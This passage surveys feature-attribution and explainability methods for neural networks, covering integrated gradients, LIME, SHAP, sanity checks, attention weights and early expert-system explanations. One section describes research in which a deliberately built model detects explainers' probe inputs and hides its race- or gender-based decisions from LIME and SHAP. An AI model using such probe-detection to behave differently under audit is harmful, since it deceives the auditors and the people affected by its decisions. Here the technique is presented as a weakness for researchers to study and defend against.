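For x₁² × x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs equal α at each point on the path, and the gradient there is (2α², α²). Averaging the gradient from α = 0 to α = 1 gives 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂, which add up to 1.

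In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough. The user can check the approximation using completeness. In the example, the scores should add up to 1, and with 100 points they add up to 1.015. If the error is too large, the user can add more points.

Other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy most of the axioms, but Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry. Later researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of axioms, each of which is satisfied only by integrated gradients within a defined class of methods.

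The original paper also reports scores for a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for. "How many" scored highly for numbers, as expected, but the name "Charles" scored highly for yes-or-no questions. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design that made it treat such atoms alike. These cases show that the scores can help researchers find real problems in a model, but not that another method would have missed them.

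### LIME

All these methods need access to the network's internals. Integrated gradients needs only the gradients of the output with respect to the input, while guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation also use the hidden units. None of them works on a model that a company offers only through a website. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had already introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which only queries the model. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around a single input, whereas TREPAN, two decades earlier, had imitated a network as a whole.

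1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. LIME deletes words and turns patches grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these outputs from which parts are present. Its weights are the scores.

The fit minimises the weighted error

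Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the original model, g is the linear one, and z is an altered copy. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. The user also limits the number of parts in the explanation, for example to ten.

The example function has two inputs, so there are only four possible copies. The output is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. If the original has weight 1, the copies with one input missing have weight ½ each, and the empty copy has weight ¼, the best-fitting linear model gives both inputs a score of 0.67. If all four have equal weight, both inputs get 0.5. The scores therefore depend on a weighting that the user has to choose. The linear model also gets the original input wrong, predicting 0.89 with the first weighting and 0.75 with the second instead of 1.

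Ribeiro and colleagues point out other limits. If a model classifies every sepia-toned photograph as "retro", no selection of patches can explain this. A linear model may also fit badly even close to the input, though users can measure how badly. LIME also draws its copies at random, which adds uncertainty to the explanation, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later stressed.

The paper offers more evidence than most earlier papers. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. In another, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the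 training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages collected separately, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled an animal a wolf if the picture had snow or a light background, and a husky otherwise. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the other two were a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

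| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The classifier also had a single, visible fault that image patches could show well.

### Shapley values and SHAP

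Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to replace LIME's arbitrary choices with a principle. They observed that LIME, relevance propagation and four other methods all explain an output as a constant plus one score for each input that is present. They then asked for three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The constant and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
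- **Missingness.** An input that is absent gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score does not fall.

Only one set of scores has all three properties, the Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. One way to compute them is to add the inputs one at a time, note how much each changes the output when it arrives, and average over every possible order. As a formula, for M inputs,

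φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs through all sets of inputs that leave out i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present.

For x₁² × x₂, whichever input is added first leaves the output at 0, because the other input is still 0. Adding the second raises the output to 1. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets a score of ½.

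| Method | Scores of x₁ and x₂ | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 and 1 | the effect of a small percentage change in each input now |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 and 1/3 | each input's part in the rise from 0 to 1 when both grow together |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | the average effect of switching each input fully on |

The Shapley values are equal because this calculation uses only input values of 0 and 1, which squaring doesn't change. Integrated gradients also uses the values in between, where squaring affects the result.

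Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. For the input (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values again divide the output equally, because it stays at 0 until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

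Exact Shapley values require every combination of inputs, and 20 inputs already have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's general method, Kernel SHAP, works from a sample of combinations. It uses LIME's procedure but replaces the weighting with

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where s is the number of inputs present and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite when all or none are present, so the linear model has to be exact in those two cases. For the example function, this removes the errors in the LIME fit and gives ½ to each input. With four inputs, a copy with one input present has a weight of ¼, the same as a copy with three present. A copy far from the original can therefore count as much as a close one, which LIME's weighting would not allow.

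Like LIME, Kernel SHAP only queries the model. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer queries than earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy. They also describe faster versions for particular kinds of model, including one for deep networks that uses the network's internal structure.

Their user studies compared attribution scores with people's judgements. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, because it adds 5 if counted first and subtracts 3 if counted second, and the average is 1. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method related to relevance propagation. This is evidence that Shapley values match an intuitive sense of fairness. The participants knew the rule for the sickness score, so the result doesn't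 show that people can work out an unknown rule from attribution scores.

### What does it mean for an input to be missing?

Most of these methods compare the input with a version that lacks some of its parts. A network usually can't accept an image with missing pixels, so someone has to choose replacement values, and the scores depend on that choice.

If the baseline for x₁² × x₂ is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), only x₁ changes on the way to (1, 1), so integrated gradients gives it the whole output. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₂ gets everything. The Shapley values change in the same way. All of these scores are correct, but each set explains the change from a different baseline.

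Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no visible signal. For photographs they use a black image, and for text they replace the list of numbers that encodes each word with zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real word. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, even if the network recognises an animal by its black nose. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) still called the choice of baseline an open research question.

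SHAP's definition avoids a single baseline by averaging the model's output over plausible values of the missing inputs, given the ones that are present. These averages are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee's approximations usually treat the inputs as independent, which can change the scores. For example, suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data the two are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the full definition gives each a score of 0.25, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Treating them as independent gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. These scores reflect what the model uses, but computing them requires running the model on combinations such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data.

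LIME's grey patches and deleted words create similar problems. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training the model on masked text, so that masking a word later no longer produces an unfamiliar input.

### Counterfactual explanations

Someone who has been refused a loan may care less about how much each factor contributed than about what would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations of this second kind in connection with the European Union's data protection law, to help people understand decisions, contest them, or get a better result in future. Suppose a lender approves applicants when x₁² × x₂ is at least 0.5, and refuses an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.4. One counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have approved the loan if x₂ had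 been 0.5. Another is that it would have approved the loan if x₁ had been about 1.12. Both explanations are true, and they don't divide the output into shares. Finding them only requires querying the model.

### Attribution for language models

Researchers still use these methods on large language models, mainly to find which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. Barez and colleagues consider them useful for debugging and a first audit, but warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same output. Later tests have also cast doubt on how well some methods reflect the model.

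An image classifier gives one output per photograph, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains that a gradient method has to be repeated at every step, and that noise can build up. Deleting words, as LIME does, can leave text that no longer makes sense. The paper's method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with the model's attention and needs no additional runs of the model.

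Attribution is also harder when a model reasons in writing, because a method may assign most of the credit for the final answer to an intermediate result the model wrote and little to the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this with a graph of influences that includes the model's earlier output. If 80% of the credit for an answer goes to an intermediate number, and 90% of the credit for that number goes to one figure in the prompt, the figure should receive 72% by this route. The researchers added such graphs to five existing attribution methods and tested them on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. On two collections of questions, the graphs improved the results in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%.

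Many commercial models only allow queries, so LIME-style surrogate models are still useful. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses such surrogates to score whole sentences instead of single words.

With full access to a model, researchers can also score its internal parts. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) starts from the direction in the model's last layer that represents the correct answer and carries it backwards, much as relevance propagation carries back a score. This scores both input tokens and internal components. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method outperformed integrated gradients and gradient times input in tests that masked tokens. Barez and colleagues note that attribution methods begin to overlap with mechanistic interpretability when researchers apply them to a model's internal representations.

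## Do attribution scores and attention weights reflect what the model computes?

Attribution methods are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which pixels or words a network relies on. From 2017 onwards, researchers tested the methods indirectly by making changes that should or should not alter the scores, then comparing the scores before and after. Several popular methods did badly, but some of the tests also turned out to be flawed.

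### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the minimal requirement that a map explaining a network should change when the network changes. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, cannot meet this requirement because it uses only the photograph, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps.

In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down until no learned weights remained. This took 17 stages for a large ImageNet network. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real categories.

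| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | passes |
| Grad-CAM | passes |
| Guided backpropagation | fails; the map hardly changes even when all weights are random |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fails in the same way |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | mixed; the picture looks similar, but the signs of the scores change |

The mixed results come from multiplying by the input. Black pixels then score 0 whatever the weights are, so a handwritten digit on a black background stays visible in the map. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But many maps show only the size of each score, and a viewer could easily mistake such a map of a randomized network for a real explanation.

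Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer to see why edges remain visible. The gradient at a pixel depends on which ReLU units around it are on. In a uniform area the same units are on everywhere, but at an edge the pattern changes, so edges stand out even if the weights are random.

### Is the randomisation test fair?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the result depends on the task. Photographs in the standard collections usually have one object in the middle. A random network may already respond to that object, and the correct map for a trained network also covers it, so the two maps can be similar even when the method is not at fault.

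They therefore designed tasks where the correct map was known and differed from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither map looked like the random network's. The method also worked on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, when only the espresso determined the label.

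Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, from examples. The maps still show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, even if it separates the evidence for "cat" and "dog" as poorly as Selvaraju and colleagues found. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but doubt that the test is useful, because both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass it on their tasks.

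Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that two kinds of test rank the methods in opposite orders. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although they do worse in the randomisation test. (Some of these critics had helped to invent relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the result.)

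They give two reasons for the discrepancy. The first is that noisy methods score well on the test. A method that returned random dots would get an excellent score because its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated, and plain gradients in deep networks are noisy.

Second, randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and strong activations tend to dominate regardless of the weights that follow. If two groups have the same number of activations, and one group's activations are at least five times as large as the other's, then under random weights the smaller group outweighs a positive contribution from the larger one at most about 6% of the time. In one network with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after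 randomising a layer remained clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that do. Researchers still use it this way. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), on image classification, applies the test to the maps of a new model.

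### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed something that should make no difference. They added a constant to every input and adjusted the biases of the first layer to cancel it:

new bias = old bias − w·m

where m is the added constant and w the unit's weights. Every later activation, every output and every gradient stays the same.

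Gradient times input can give the same pixel a different score when the input scale shifts, even if the network is adjusted to keep its output the same. For example, a one-pixel network that computes 2x has an output of 2 and a score of 2 at x = 1. If the input scale shifts down by 1, the pixel's value becomes 0, and the adjusted network computes 2x + 2, which still gives an output of 2 but a score of 0.

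Kindermans and colleagues did this with a network for handwritten digits, shifting the pixel values from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions, but gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation did not. Integrated gradients gave the same map when the baseline was a black image, because the value for black shifted with the scale, but not when it was all zeros.

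They could also choose the constant to produce a misleading map. When they added a checkerboard pattern to the images and adjusted the biases to compensate, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried. A user who added the same pattern to the baseline would get the original map back, so the problem is mainly the choice of baseline. But someone who receives a finished model may not know how its developers prepared the data.

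Guided backpropagation passes this test but fails the randomisation test on ordinary images, while gradient times input does poorly on both. The tests check different properties, so passing one is little evidence that a method will pass the others.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Sundararajan and colleagues had rejected the most direct test, deleting the highest-scoring pixels, because the damaged images look unlike anything in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this problem by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The trained network's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on such damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so they still contained most of the useful information.

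Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and repeat this five times.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. A good method should cause a larger drop.

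On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

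Retraining produces a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. If several regions contain the same information, the new network can learn to use a region that the original ignored. Accuracy may then stay high even though the method correctly identified what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing pixels in several steps, since accuracy should drop sharply once all copies of the information are gone.

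The two successful variants may also owe part of their success to the shape of the regions they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these variants deleted whole objects, while the others deleted scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on small colour photographs. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, did well, and the paper's own method did as well once its maps were smoothed.

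Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this suspicion with two kinds of removal that don't depend on the model. One deleted scattered pixels from each bird photograph, and the other deleted the same share of the photograph as a single rectangle in a random place.

| Share removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
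|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 70% | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A random rectangle would therefore look like an excellent explanation. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real attribution methods, and the average score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a map more informative about the network.

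They also prove that a map can improve its score while losing all information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels and the label equals the first. A processing step ranks the first pixel higher, whatever the original map looks like. The test then always removes the only informative pixel and gives the best possible score to a map that is the same for every model.

This bias towards smooth maps may explain much of the winning methods' advantage. It explains less well why the plain gradient scored worse than random removal, since randomly scattered pixels are not smooth either. Part of the reason may be that the gaps left by removed pixels can trace an object's outline and so help the retrained network. A later variant, ROAD, makes the gaps less conspicuous, but blurring the maps still improved scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

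### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP judge a model by its outputs on altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. Its model would behave one way on real cases and another way on the altered ones:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

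Here f is the discriminatory model that the company wants to use and ψ is a harmless one. The combined model e needs a detector to tell the two kinds of input apart. To train one, Slack and colleagues made altered copies of real records, as LIME or SHAP does, and trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish the copies from the originals.

Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 defendants from Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory models used only race or, for the loans, gender. The harmless models used features unrelated to these, such as a column of invented values. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any test case, although the combined model still decided real cases by race or gender alone.

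The attack requires a developer who wants to deceive, and it is not evidence that discrimination is hidden this way in ordinary models. But the weakness it exposes also affects models built in good faith, because the scores depend partly on how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, and no training data constrain that behaviour. An auditor who can query the model could test for bias more directly by changing only the race in real records, though a detector may also flag some of these altered records as unusual. Researchers have also worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

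### What a score cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies even without deception. They consider a user who wants to know how a small change in one input would affect the output. An applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, or a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. The user has to use only the attribution scores to choose between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls".

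Their theorem covers methods that are complete, so that the scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, so that each input keeps its own score when the model simply adds up separate functions of the inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both. It has two main assumptions:

- The baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about. A black image or a set of training examples usually does.
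- The kind of model is flexible enough to behave in one way inside that range and in another way outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are.

Suppose a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and its output is 1 at both. Completeness requires a score of 1 − 1 = 0. One model with these outputs is flat everywhere. Another dips to 0.5 halfway and is rising at the actual input. A third climbs to 1.5 halfway and is falling at the actual input. All three get a score of 0, so a user cannot tell from the score which way the output will move if the input increases slightly.

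Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores, it satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, both for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and already reaches this limit.

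The result contradicts some common interpretations of the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interprets Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. In general, a zero score does not imply that an input has no effect, and a positive score does not imply that raising the input raises the output.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so real networks could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and found the correct answers by varying one input at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

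The theorem leaves several possibilities open. If the model is linear, attribution methods give the right answer. For small enough changes, the plain gradient does too. Users can also query the model directly. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a range of width δ, n random queries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

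With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries find the effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows quickly when several inputs vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten pixels. Even so, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then looking for a method that answers it. Despite the theorem, the scores still correctly divide up the difference between the output and the baseline, but this often isn't what the user wants to know.

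*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit, for rankings of inputs that carry nearly the same information. Suppose income and rent are so closely related that one accurate model relies on income and another on rent. A ranking that places the same input higher for both models is wrong about at least one of them. To avoid this error, the ranking must either change between models or leave the two inputs unordered.

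### When explanations disagree

People who use these methods at work often get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed.

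Almost none of them worried about differences in the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared about which inputs came out on top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

If one method's top four inputs are income, age, debt and savings, and another's are debt, income, rent and job, their feature agreement is 2/4 = 0.5. Rank agreement is stricter because it counts only inputs in the same position on both lists, so here it is 0.

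They applied the measures to six attribution methods, four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed for all types of model and data. In a separate survey, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

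Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the function x₁² × x₂, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values gave three different sets of scores because each method measures something different. Practitioners often treat the scores as if they measured the same thing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. This spares users conflicting scores, but the methods could still agree on misleading ones.

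Researchers still don't agree on how to decide which method is most faithful. Song and colleagues, who presented their work at a 2026 workshop, call the choice of faithfulness measure contentious. They are concerned partly because researchers now also use attribution scores to search for circuits, so a flawed benchmark could mislead them there too.

### Attention as a built-in explanation

Some networks seem to provide their own attribution scores. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent network for translation. Earlier networks had squeezed the whole source sentence into one hidden state before writing the translation. With attention, the network can look back at the hidden state h_i of every source word each time it writes a new word. It computes a relevance score e_i for each source word, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1,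 and takes a weighted average:

α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

c = Σ_i α_i × h_i

The weights α_i look like an explanation because they show how much of each source word's hidden state goes into the next word. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French as "zone économique européenne", the largest weights followed the reversed word order. Researchers soon added attention to networks for other language tasks and published heat maps of the weights as explanations.

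In a recurrent network, each word's hidden state also contains information about neighbouring words, so a large attention weight on a hidden state is not necessarily a large weight on the word itself. For example, three words might have hidden states that are single numbers, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of 0.899. Moving the large weight from the first word to the last gives 0.906. The heat map now highlights a different word, but the rest of the network receives almost the same number.

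### Is attention explanation?

In their 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether this happens in practice. They trained recurrent networks with attention to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. The attention weights usually correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word.

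They then changed only the attention weights, keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights at random among the words of a text, and in many cases the output hardly changed. In another, they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the output nearly the same, and they found such "adversarial" weights for many texts. They argued that if two very different heat maps go with the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

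Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, whereas a network computes its weights from the text using parameters learned together with all its others. There may be no single trained network that produces all the new weights. A second possible explanation also doesn't make the first one false. Whether it matters depends on whether "explanation" means the only account of a decision or one plausible account.

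Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter experiments:

- **Equal weights.** They gave every word the same weight and retrained the network. On some of the tasks accuracy hardly suffered, so attention was not doing much there and those tasks could not settle the question.
- **Different starting points.** They retrained the same network from several random starting weights to see how much attention varies without any adversary.
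- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the attention weights of a trained network to a simpler one that processes each word separately. These weights helped it more than equal weights did, so they contained information about which words matter.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole network to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. This was possible to some extent, but the weights it learned were less useful to the simpler network.

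The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a heat map of attention does not by itself establish why a network gave an answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights can still carry information, and that researchers have to check this for each task and model. Also in 2019, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith removed attention weights from trained networks and found that a weight's size was often a poor guide to whether removing it would change the decision.

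Most of these experiments used recurrent networks, while the field was already moving to transformers, which apply attention many times in many layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?*, their history of the field, that studies of the transformer BERT had found both correlational and causal links between attention and grammar. They also note that researchers have long had remedies for some of the problems with raw weights. One is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, because a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. Another is to follow the weights through all the layers, since each position in the upper layers already mixes information from many words.

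Researchers never agreed on a simple yes or no, but they changed how they work. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic interpretability researchers still display attention patterns much like saliency maps, but more often back them up with causal experiments. For example, a researcher might notice that one attention component in a transformer gives high weight to an earlier name, then disable that component to see whether the model still produces the name.

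## How did "explainable AI" become the name of a field?

Many researchers now place attribution methods and attention maps in the field of explainable AI. The phrase appeared in a 2004 paper about a military training game. It became common after 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a funding programme with that name. Some programs explained their own conclusions before the phrase existed. They followed rules that people could read, but their explanations often failed to satisfy users.

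### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN was a 1970s expert system that helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from experts, each with a number indicating how certain its conclusion was. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It searched for rules that could settle the goal and checked their conditions, treating each unknown condition as a new goal. If necessary, it prompted the doctor for information.

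MYCIN stored these goals and rules in a "history tree", which it used to answer questions about its reasoning. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types commands:

- **WHY** moves one step up the tree and displays the rule that MYCIN is trying to apply. The program already knows that the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.
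- **WHY** again moves up another step. MYCIN needs the family in order to determine the organism's identity.
- **HOW**, followed by the number of the statement about oxygen, moves down the tree to the rule that established it.
- **HOW** for the staining result produces "You said so" and the number of the question that the doctor had answered.

MYCIN's explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because it displayed the rules it was using, translated into English with templates. No attribution method for neural networks has this advantage.

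### What a trace of the rules leaves out

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Nobody had stored this reason in MYCIN, which did not need it to give correct advice, so the program could display the rule but not justify it.

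A trace also did not show why some conditions were in a rule. One rule applied if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the age condition to avoid asking about them, not as medical evidence. Similarly, students could learn nothing about medicine from the order in which MYCIN considered hypotheses, because the program tried rules in the order people had entered them.

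Clancey did not think more detail always helped. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue down to chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied once they learn about the teeth. Some satisfying explanations are even wrong. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited this account, but it still helped students remember the rule.

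In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout found the same gap in a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. When a patient had a certain thyroid condition, the trace showed that the program had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The first two steps were record-keeping, and the trace gave no reason for giving the patient less of the drug. Swartout compared this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

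Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the advisory program. It started from medical facts and general principles, such as lowering the dose for a patient with a condition that makes the drug's harmful effects worse. XPLAIN recorded how it derived each step, so it could later trace a reduced dose back to the principle behind it. This works only if people can state the knowledge in advance, which the designers of a neural network usually can't do because the weights come from training.

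### A platoon that answers questions

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) is about Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army captains to lead about 120 soldiers in urban combat. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso wanted players to understand why the computer-controlled soldiers behaved as they did. Otherwise players might blame the software for a failure that their own orders had caused.

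The game recorded thousands of events in each mission, such as shots and new tasks. Afterwards, a player could replay the mission, click on a soldier and pick from a menu of questions about the soldier's platoon. The game answered by filling in a sentence template with details it had recorded. If the player asked about the platoon's mission, for example, the answer might be that the platoon was clearing a building by securing its perimeter and then assaulting it.

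An early version also explained the behaviour of smaller groups of soldiers. The developers removed these explanations, partly because they revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine, and so hid a real fault from the player.

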